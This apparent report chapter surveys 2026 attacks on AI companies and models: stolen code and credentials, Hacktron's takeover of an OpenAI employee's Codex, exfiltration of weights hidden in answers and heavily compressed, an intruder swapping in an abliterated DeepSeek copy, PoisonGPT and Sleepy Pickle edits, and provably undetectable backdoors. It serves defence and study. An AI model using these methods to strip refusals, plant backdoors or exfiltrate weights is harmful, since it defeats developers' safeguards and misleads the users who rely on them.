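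Police arrested two alleged members of the group on 26 August, men of 21 and 23 from Western Australia, and charged them with computer offences. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports the Australian Federal Police's estimate that the campaign involved more than 1,000 organisations, over 500,000 stolen credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, called the group "not especially sophisticated" and thought its strength was quickly applying techniques that others had published. The worm was a copy of one that unknown attackers had released in 2025.

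About three weeks after the arrests, the code was advertised for sale again. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, dates the new advertisement to 17 September and reports that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, notes that the files looked much like those from May, with overlapping repository names. If someone was reselling the May files, there was no new break-in and Mistral's denial was true.

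The September seller may also have had nothing to sell. The names had been public since May, so a fraudster could have copied them into a new advertisement. If the files were real, either the first sellers kept a copy or their buyer passed one on. In that case the promise of a single buyer was worthless, as such promises generally are, and a company that pays for its stolen code can at most delay its spread.

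### Hacktron and OpenAI's private code, July 2026

The Mistral thieves may have got little that was central to the company's models. In July 2026, three researchers at the security start-up Hacktron, who were looking for flaws to report, came close to something more valuable at OpenAI. Their account, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), can be partly checked against OpenAI's statements.

They began on 23 July with OpenAI's public community forum, which ran on another company's software, Discourse. Visitors could sign in with their OpenAI accounts, and the researchers guessed that whoever controlled the forum might gain something from those sign-ins. On 25 July, a flaw in how Discourse handled uploaded images let them take over the forum's server, and from there they obtained forum users' sign-in tokens.

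The more serious flaw was in OpenAI's own sign-in system, which accepted the forum's tokens for ChatGPT and for Codex, the company's coding agent. This let the researchers enter users' accounts without the users doing anything. Some of these users worked at OpenAI, and one had connected Codex to the company's private code on GitHub. The researchers asked this employee's Codex to propose a small change to that code, and it did. They did all this in less than 72 hours, without breaking into GitHub or guessing a password.

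The researchers reached OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository for the code of many projects. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, people familiar with OpenAI's systems described it as a large store of the company's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its models faster and more efficient. They did not think it held model weights. GitHub numbers the proposals and discussion threads in each repository from one, and the researchers' proposal was number 1,186,742, so engineers and their agents had already opened more than a million there.

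The proposal would have edited a documentation file to add the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (for "proof of concept") and links to two social media accounts. Nobody at OpenAI accepted it, so the code did not change.

The researchers could have opened files, but they say they stopped testing to avoid doing so. OpenAI told the Journal that its review had found "limited reads" of private information about the repository and of code changes. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because an agent has to look at a repository to propose a change to it, and the reads OpenAI found may be the ones Codex made while doing that. The public can't check this because it doesn't have OpenAI's logs.

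A company can restrict who changes its code much more tightly than who reads it. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that GitHub can require a named colleague's approval before a change takes effect. Permission to read, however, applies to a whole repository, so an account can't be limited to one folder of a monorepo. An attacker with one employee's account would therefore need a second person's approval to alter the code, but could steal the company's methods by copying everything the employee can see.

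OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first report. It narrowed what the forum's tokens could do, cancelled the affected ones, and paid Hacktron $6,500. It said that its bug bounty programme had excluded testing of the forum, and that the award was for the flaw in OpenAI's own system. After this attack and the one on Hugging Face, the company audited its defences. Greg Brockman, its president, said it had taken a quarter of its production engineers off their projects to do this, and that they had found and fixed "a number of serious issues".

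According to Hacktron, anyone who took over the forum could have used the route until then. Neither company has reported signs that anyone else did. That is mildly reassuring at best, because Hacktron tried related flaws on several other companies over two months and knows of only one, Shopify, that noticed.

### A staff forum and an engineer's notes

An attacker can also steal a company's methods without taking its code. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and copied details of how its technology was designed. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company's executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed that the hacker had taken no information about customers and was a private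 individual with no ties to a foreign government.

No outsider can say what the hacker learned. But engineers' discussions may be more useful to a competitor than the code, because in them engineers explain why they did something and complain about what didn't work.

The trade-secret case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is better documented because it went to trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networks and software in Google's AI supercomputers. While still employed at Google, Ding was setting up an AI company in China. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

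Ding's conviction for economic espionage under US law establishes that the material was secret and that he took it to benefit China's government. It does not show that anyone used the material to build a better computer, and no public evidence from the cases in this section shows a competitor producing a stronger model from stolen code or documents.

### Does leaked code matter without data, computing power and staff?

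Some people conclude from this that leaked code is mostly an embarrassment. To train a good model, a competitor also needs enormous amounts of data, thousands of expensive chips, and people who understand the code.

Anyone who compiled Clearview's code, for example, would have had the app but not the company database of faces that it searches. Once Clearview changed its keys and closed the server, the copy would have been of little use.

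A larger case came in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) attributes the leak to a packaging error. The code revealed internal plans and gave competitors a close look at a successful product. But Claude Code works by sending requests to Anthropic's models, which did not leak. The harm that followed most quickly had little to do with the code's contents. In IBM's *The Claude Code source code leak*, security specialists discuss attackers who used interest in the leak to spread malware through fake copies of the code.

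TeamPCP asked $25,000 for what it described as the internal training and serving code of one of Europe's best-known AI developers, and was open to offers. Some engineers who write such code earn more than that in a month. If the code had been the key to building competitive models, a seller should have been able to get far more for it.

However, the low price is weaker evidence than it seems that the code has little value. A buyer on a criminal forum cannot inspect the code properly, cannot sue if it is fake, and knows that the seller may sell it again. Legitimate companies, which could make the best use of the code, mostly won't bid at all. Stolen paintings sell at a small fraction of their value for the same reasons.

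The argument that a thief would lack the data, chips and staff to use stolen code doesn't apply to the competitors with most reason to want a leading developer's methods, because they already have all three. Suppose that a training run costs $100 million in computing time and that a method in the stolen code would cut this by a fifth. A rival laboratory that was already going to do such a run would save $20 million, and the same again on the next one, while a thief without a cluster would save nothing.

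A lack of skilled staff may also become less of a barrier. A thief used to need experts who could understand somebody else's code, often with no documentation and with references to systems the thief did not have. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, points out that coding agents are built to search a large codebase and work out how its parts fit together, and do so much faster than a human attacker. An agent still cannot supply data or chips, but it makes a stolen monorepo of a million changes easier to use than it would have been a few years ago.

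Two of the four uses never depended on these things. Logging in with a stolen key doesn't require a cluster. Finding flaws requires skill and time, but less of both than before. Hacktron's researchers say that their two-month project against OpenAI, Slack, Meta and others cost less than $3,000 in model usage. Claude Opus 4.8 failed over several sessions to produce a reliable attack on the forum software, but its successor, Opus 5, produced one within hours of its release. That software's code is public. Thieves who hold a company's private code can use the same models on it, and they have no reason to report the flaws they find.

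How quickly stolen material loses its value depends on what was taken. A developer who notices the theft can cancel stolen keys within hours, as Clearview and OpenAI did, and can repair flaws if its own engineers find them before the thief does. The developer cannot cancel a stolen method, which keeps its value until somebody publishes it or other laboratories work it out. Because researchers move between companies, that may take a few months or a couple of years, but there is no good public estimate of the time.

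Stolen app code is therefore of little use to a criminal gang that wants to compete with the app's maker, though gangs rarely want to do that. Stolen training methods are more useful to a well-funded laboratory or a government, because the code is what they lack. These thieves are also the least likely to advertise what they have on a forum. The known cases mostly involve sellers and researchers who publish their findings, which probably makes code theft look less useful than it is.

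## How are model weights and training data stolen?

Stolen weights are useful to many more people than stolen code, because the developer has already used the data, chips and staff time needed to produce them. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost, but still needs the model's structure, which the files may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens of text.

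The thief also escapes the owner's supervision. A company that sells access to a model can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but only when the model runs on its own machines. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training stays in the stolen weights, but a thief can remove much of it with a little more training.

Defenders have reason to concentrate on weights because they are easier to protect than a company's other secrets. According to RAND, a model's structure is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many engineers need to know it. Most people who work with the weights only need to run the model, so a company can give them a program that passes on requests and answers but does not let them copy the file. In a later report on research methods, RAND wrote that a company can gather its weights in one guarded place, while its know-how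 is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories.

### Why size protects the weights

A leading model is also an unusually large thing to steal. One trillion parameters (another name for weights) at one byte each take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 100 million bits a second needs about 22 hours to send them. If the developer limits the machine to sending out 100 gigabytes a day, the theft takes ten days. Compressing the file tenfold cuts the 22 hours to a little over two and the ten days to one. The 5 gigabytes of Mistral code that criminals advertised in May would have taken less than seven minutes over the same connection.

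Size offers little protection without the limit, because data centres often have connections of 10 billion bits a second or more. At that speed, an intruder could send the whole terabyte in 13 minutes.

A strict limit on outgoing data is practical if a developer's model only writes text. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes, so a limit of 100 gigabytes a day would cover more than three million users. Half an hour of video comes to more than a gigabyte, so the same limit would cover fewer than 90 people who each watched that much a day. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on machines that send only its compact output to other machines, which then produce the sound and pictures.

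RAND recommends that hardware enforce the limit on network traffic, so that an intruder who controls the software can't lift it. The experts it interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely harm the service. Such a limit doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, and it protects only the copies behind it.

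### How much a thief can compress the weights

Brown and colleagues studied a thief who has already broken into a machine that serves a model to the public and can read the weights there. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief can't simply send the file. Instead, the thief opens fake user accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers that go to them. The number of days this takes is

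T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction that remains after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. For a model of GPT-4's estimated size, 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, the paper assumes at most 200,000 fake accounts and hidden data in at most a tenth of each answer. With those maximum values, the formula gives these times:

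| What each user receives per day | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The thief fails if the defender notices the theft before the last piece has left. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so a theft that takes T days has a 0.999^T chance of success. For the text-only service, compression raises that chance from about 0.25% to 83%.

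The daily chance of detection is a guess that favors the thief, but compression still matters if defenders are much better at detecting theft. With a 5% chance of detection each day, a thief who attacked the service with text and images would succeed about once in 400 attempts without compression, and again about 83% of the time with it. The calculation ignores two things that would help defenders. Sending more data may make a thief easier to notice, and defenders may also notice the computing work of compressing the weights on the victim's machines.

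Companies already compress models twofold or fourfold to run them more cheaply. These models must work well as soon as they load, but a thief has time to repair a damaged one. Brown and colleagues therefore compressed the weights much more heavily. They divided the weights into small groups, clustered similar groups, and stored only each group's cluster number and a table of cluster averages. They repeated this up to four times on the remaining errors.

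To rebuild the model, the researchers looked up the averages, added them together and then fine-tuned the result, meaning they trained it a little further. Fine-tuning the smaller of their two test models took a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of what its developer had used. Fine-tuning random weights on the same text produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the rebuilt model's knowledge must have come from the stolen weights.

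Researchers tested two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, on a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
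| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed fourteenfold, which the paper rounds up to sixteenfold. The larger model lost 22 points at elevenfold compression, though Brown and colleagues used only a twentieth as much text to repair it. Their time estimates use 32-fold compression, more than any in the table, and a thief who compressed a model that much should expect to lose a noticeable part of its ability.

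The paper also claims that up to 100-fold compression is possible with minimal trade-offs, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed the weights of Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta, 160-fold and found that the rebuilt weights were close to the originals. They didn't have the computing resources to check whether the rebuilt model could still answer questions. Larger models may be easier to compress, but Llama-3-70B has less than a tenth as many weights as the trillion-parameter model above.

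Brown and colleagues also tested three defences. The first was to fine-tune a model so that its weights looked more random and were harder to compress. This raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%.

The second defence was to keep changing the weights while the thief copies them, so that pieces copied on different days do not fit together. The model multiplies certain pairs of weight tables, Q and K, and uses only the product QᵀK. The defender can pick a new matrix O every few minutes and replace Q with O⁻ᵀQ and K with OK, which leaves the product unchanged because O⁻¹O cancels out. But a thief can use the constant product to convert the pieces to a common form. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer and recovered its useful content in tens of training steps. Doing the whole model at once was much harder, but they concluded that the defence is not enough on its own.

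The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when the defender made that copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it perfectly after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. They consider it the most promising of the three because it adds so little overhead. It doesn't prevent theft, though, and they did not test it against somebody trying to remove it. The thief in their scenario would also alter the weights far more than this test did, by compressing them and then fine-tuning on a billion tokens.

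### RAND's five security levels

Few developers could defend their weights against every attacker, so they need a way to specify which attackers they can stop. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attacker each should stop. It also listed measures for each level, including all those of the levels below.

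| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central storage, programs that let staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
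| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on output enforced by hardware, encryption of the weights while in use, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND did not think anyone could reach SL5 in 2024, and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for SL5.

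The levels combine the judgements of experts who often disagreed, though they mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined major state. RAND also used expert opinion to estimate how likely various attackers were to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack. For example, it gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and using an existing flaw in a developer's machine-learning software, and the most capable state more than 80%.

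### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported security assessments that place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper attributed the classification to two unnamed people, according to the Reuters story in Daily Sabah, and Reuters could not verify it. RAND wrote the security levels as guidelines, without an official test, so any rating also depends on the assessor's judgement.

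Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that a defence against China would need to be well above that (Mehta, 2026: *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Mehta adds that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. In *Security*, an earlier talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

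Anthropic's reported rating is therefore close to what the company itself admits, while OpenAI's depends on Rosen and the two anonymous sources. Protothema reports that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. Its statement neither confirms nor denies the rating. Anthropic said that defending the most powerful models against states is a matter of national security and requires more investment and cooperation with government.

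A company just below SL3 may still have gaps that a strong criminal group or an insider could use. Press coverage mostly described the threat as coming from foreign states.

According to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of development computers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) had reported in October that the company delayed training to improve its protection against weight theft. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes new, highly restricted clusters for the most sensitive models and reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, a number that is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Dario Amodei,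 the chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

### Has anyone stolen a leading closed model?

As of 5 December 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed that outside hackers stole the weights of a leading closed model, meaning one whose developer does not release the weights. According to Ynet, the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

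RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. In both, someone with authorized access passed on the weights. In 2023, a copy of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online while Meta was sharing it with approved researchers. In early 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model. Hackers have also stolen models from companies that are not leading AI developers, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

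The lack of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen such a model, because they would probably try to sell it or demand payment. It is much weaker evidence about states, which could use a stolen model secretly. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Many of the attackers in these cases also stay in a system for years before anyone finds them.

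### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Two of the confirmed thefts of 2026 were from suppliers that serve many developers. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, including the software companies Notion and Cursor, suffered two breaches in October.

Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that somebody had used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. The intruders took account and billing information, as well as "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited number of accounts. Fireworks has not explained what "incomplete models" means. It could mean checkpoints from customers' unfinished training runs, which would make this a confirmed theft of weights, though not of a leading developer's model. Investigators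 from the security company Palo Alto Networks linked the attack to a known criminal group that works for money.

The second breach came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The attackers breached the provider on 23 October, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The next day, they used the provider to reach the development machines and ran their own program on them. They stole internal data, invoices, payment records, datasets and other AI-related data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks has not said who was responsible, and there is no public evidence that the same group carried out both breaches.

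Changing every password after the first breach would not have protected Fireworks from the second, because the weakness was at another company. Notion, a Fireworks customer, used the service to classify how its customers used AI and to run models whose weights are public. Fireworks told Notion about the incident on 2 November and about possible access to customer data on 6 November, nearly two weeks after the intrusion. Notion disconnected its systems and deleted its data at Fireworks, but that could not affect any copies the thieves already had.

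The thieves may have wanted the secrets more than the datasets. Fireworks connected its breaches to a series of attacks that Google's investigators call "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen keys to run AI models at the victim's expense or resell the access. Greig reports that Google saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and $1 million in total at some organisations. Criminals can exploit a powerful model this way without stealing a terabyte of weights.

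### Mercor and the LiteLLM package, March 2026

Mercor recruits experts, including doctors and lawyers, to produce training data for customers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A breach at such a company can expose both the data and what its customers are trying to teach their models.

BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* describes how the attack began when TeamPCP, the group that later advertised Mistral's code, exploited a badly configured build process at Trivy, a program that searches software for known flaws. This gave the group the token for publishing LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects applications to AI services. In late March the group uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and AI service keys from the machines that installed them. The maintainers removed the malicious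 code within hours of its discovery, but developers download LiteLLM millions of times a day.

Mercor has confirmed this route in general terms, saying it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). LiteLLM confirmed the hack on its own systems, according to The Record. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists Mercor as the first victim to officially disclose. Mercor has not said which of its credentials the package took or how the thieves got from there to its data.

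Accounts differ more on what they stole. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed the theft and offered the data for auction. Nolan reports that the gang claimed to have up to four terabytes, including source code and database records, while The Record mentions hundreds of gigabytes. The published samples appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the thieves also got customers' datasets and secret project details were unconfirmed in early April, and Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims.

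If the larger figure is right, the thieves copied four times as much data as the weights of the trillion-parameter model in the example above. Copying it would take almost four days over a connection of 100 million bits a second. Even small pieces of training data are valuable, so a thief who is interrupted halfway can sell what they have, whereas half of a model's weights is worth very little.

Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). This is one of the monitor's AI-written summaries, like the one that overstated the Mistral theft.

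A private group on the chat service Discord reportedly used the stolen data to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to only about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report of the incident. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that access with details of Anthropic's past practices from the Mercor data to guess where the model was. The group got in on the day of the announcement and was still using the model about two weeks later, though not for cyber-attacks, according to Bloomberg. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. There was no report that the group had copied the weights.

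## How can an intruder change a model without being noticed?

An intruder with write access to a company's systems can change what its model does by altering the model's weights or the code around it. The intruder can also leave both unchanged and redirect customers' requests to a different model.

### Code, weights and the choice of model

The code around a model determines the model's input and what happens to its answers. It includes the standing instructions, the filters, and the chat template, which arranges a user's messages into the form used in training. A one-line change to any of these can affect every answer, and reviewers can easily miss it among the other changes engineers make each day.

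In May 2025 somebody changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, without permission. According to xAI, the person bypassed its review process. Users noticed within hours because Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about other things. A change that affected only one topic or one customer could have lasted much longer.

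Chat templates get less scrutiny than programs, although some applications run code from them. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* describes two models that a user uploaded to Hugging Face in mid-November 2026 with malware hidden after the end of the model data. At first nothing in the files could start the malware, so anyone who tested the models in the first week would have seen them behave normally. On 26 November the uploader updated the chat template, and applications that loaded the new version ran the malware.

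Altered weights are harder to spot than altered code because nobody can read them. The file keeps its size and format and loads as before. Developers usually test a model most thoroughly just before release, so those tests may miss a change made afterwards.

An intruder can switch models without touching the original files. A setting in the serving system links the name that customers use to a particular set of weights. If the intruder links that name to different weights, the original model stays in the registry, and an engineer who inspects it finds nothing wrong. Customers see only the name, and they expect answers to vary a little because language models choose their words partly at random.

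### Prime Intellect, November 2026

Prime Intellect rents out computing power and runs open models for customers, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Customers' programs send requests to an endpoint, an address on Prime Intellect's servers. According to the company's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, published on 19 November, an intruder replaced a deployment behind that endpoint with an altered copy of the model. The copy answered requests from 01:24 UTC on 8 November until 06:35 UTC on 10 November, a little over 53 hours.

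The copy was "abliterated", meaning that somebody had modified it to reduce or remove its refusals. In the usual method, an engineer compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction in which the two differ most, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer represent that direction. This takes far less computing power than training. The intruder probably didn't have to do it, since the altered weights were already public. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers had tagged with terms such as "abliterated" and "uncensored". Together they had 22 million downloads in 30 days.

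The intruder did not change the chat template, the serving configuration or the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). Prime Intellect later tested the altered weights on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on τ-bench, which measures how well a model uses tools and follows rules. It reports no effect on either capability benchmark but does not publish the scores. The results on three sets of harmful requests were very different.

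| Test set | Requests | Genuine model refused | Altered copy refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

A customer who monitored only the quality of the endpoint's answers would therefore have had no reason to worry. The most affected customers were those who relied on the model's refusals as a safeguard, for example in a public chatbot. Prime Intellect contacted the affected customers and advised those who depended on refusals to review the answers from that period. It has not published how many requests the copy answered.

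It is not clear who first noticed the swap. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the public learned of it through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different hosts. OpenRouter emailed the customers concerned, and one of them posted the email, which attributed the swap to "an attacker with administrative access". According to Faisal, traffic started returning to the original model at 05:38 UTC on 10 November, about 52 hours after the swap, so somebody had probably noticed by then. The endpoint has served no requests since 13 November, when the company took the cluster out of service.

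Prime Intellect has not explained how the intruder got in, and nobody has publicly identified the person or group. The motive is also unclear. Anyone could download the same weights, so the intruder gained no new model. The intruder may have wanted free use of somebody else's chips, but that would not require giving the altered copy to paying customers. It may have been a prank, or a test of whether anyone would notice.

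The company found no evidence that the intruder recorded customers' requests or reached other models, other clusters or any keys. Investigators recovered every known version of the intruder's proxy, a program that relays requests, and examined the disks and memory of each machine involved. This is better evidence than the company's policy of not logging requests, since someone with administrative access could have logged them anyway. The account comes from the company itself, which published it while the investigation was still open.

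Other hosts have missed intrusions until outsiders told them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes how the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million test prompts, each containing a fake password that would raise an alarm if anyone tried it. At least three providers showed signs of leaking customers' data, and none of them knew. Those cases involved theft of prompts and have no public link to Prime Intellect.

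### PoisonGPT and Sleepy Pickle

Anyone who sent the altered DeepSeek model a harmful request could easily tell that it had been changed. Researchers had shown years earlier that an attacker could make a much smaller change.

In July 2023 Mithril Security, a French start-up, published a demonstration called PoisonGPT. The company edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. On ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise hateful text, the edited and original models differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

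The editing method, ROME, changes a single table of weights in the model. If W is the table, the edited version is

W′ = W + uvᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers. When the model processes an internal pattern k, the table now produces Wk + u(v·k). The researcher chooses v so that v·k is large for patterns about the chosen subject and close to zero for nearly everything else, and chooses u so that it pushes the model towards the false answer. Most questions therefore get the same answer as before, which is why a general test barely moves.

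PoisonGPT depended on users misreading the publisher's name and didn't involve a break-in. An intruder with write access to the real publisher's account could release the same edited model under the correct name.

Sleepy Pickle, an attack that the security company Trail of Bits published in June 2024, changes a model while it loads. The attacker adds a small program to a pickle file, and when a user loads the model, the program edits the weights in the computer's memory. The attacker never has to save the altered weights to disk, so an investigator who extracts only the weights from the file finds the original ones. Trail of Bits used the method to make a model recommend bleach as a cure for flu. The program can also replace the functions that handle a model's input and output, for example to record what users type or to add a malicious link to a summary.

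Both demonstrations show that a targeted change can go undetected in general testing, and that checking the stored weights may not be enough to catch it. They don't show that criminals have made such a change to a widely used model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A tester who knew that something was wrong with PoisonGPT could find the false answer by asking enough questions about history. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether an attacker could hide a change from any tester. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The trainer could sell customers a secret way to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan.

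Honest training produces a classifier h that answers 1 or −1. A malicious trainer produces another classifier, h̃, together with a secret key. Given any input x, someone with the key can compute a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which covers any test that people could realistically run on a large model.

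The paper proves two main results, which differ in what the tester can see. The first applies to any classifier, provided that the tester can only send inputs and read the outputs. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a component to the model that looks for a valid signature in the least significant digits of the input and reverses the model's answer if it finds one. Nobody without the key can forge a signature, so a tester could send inputs for years without triggering the component, even with the original model available for comparison. Someone who could read the whole network might well find it.

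The other result allows the tester to see everything. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) lists what this includes: every weight, every parameter and the training data. The proof covers a much narrower class of models. In random Fourier features, an older method, the program computes many features of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b))

with g and b drawn at random, and training only decides how much weight each feature gets. The malicious trainer draws the g's from a slightly different distribution, so that for a secret vector s, g·s is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then moves every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign. The score is a weighted sum of the cosines, so its sign reverses too. Telling these g's from honest random numbers would require solving a problem, Continuous Learning With Errors, that cryptographers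 believe to be hard.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of a common type. All their results depend on the assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard and that the attacker controls training.

The full-access results do not cover today's large language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) attributes this limit to the results' reliance on a single layer, whose untampered weights come from a known random distribution that the attacker can imitate. Training a deep network does not produce weights with such a simple, known distribution. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key to the Fourier backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without it can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

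Later researchers have extended these results. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version of the signature backdoor for image classification, though checking the signatures took a lot of computing power. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) proved a full-access result for language models using a cryptographic tool that is still far too slow to use. In the same year, Draguns and colleagues wrote a backdoor directly into a language model's weights so that no efficient tester could trigger it. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the Draguns method does not hide the presence of a backdoor.

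Bogdanov and colleagues obtained a stronger guarantee for a restricted class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random table A that compresses n input numbers into m, the inputs must be whole numbers, and the other layers must not greatly enlarge or shrink differences between their inputs. The trainer chooses A together with a secret vector z for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the network gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x, although the two inputs may look quite different. They demonstrated this with pictures of ankle boots.

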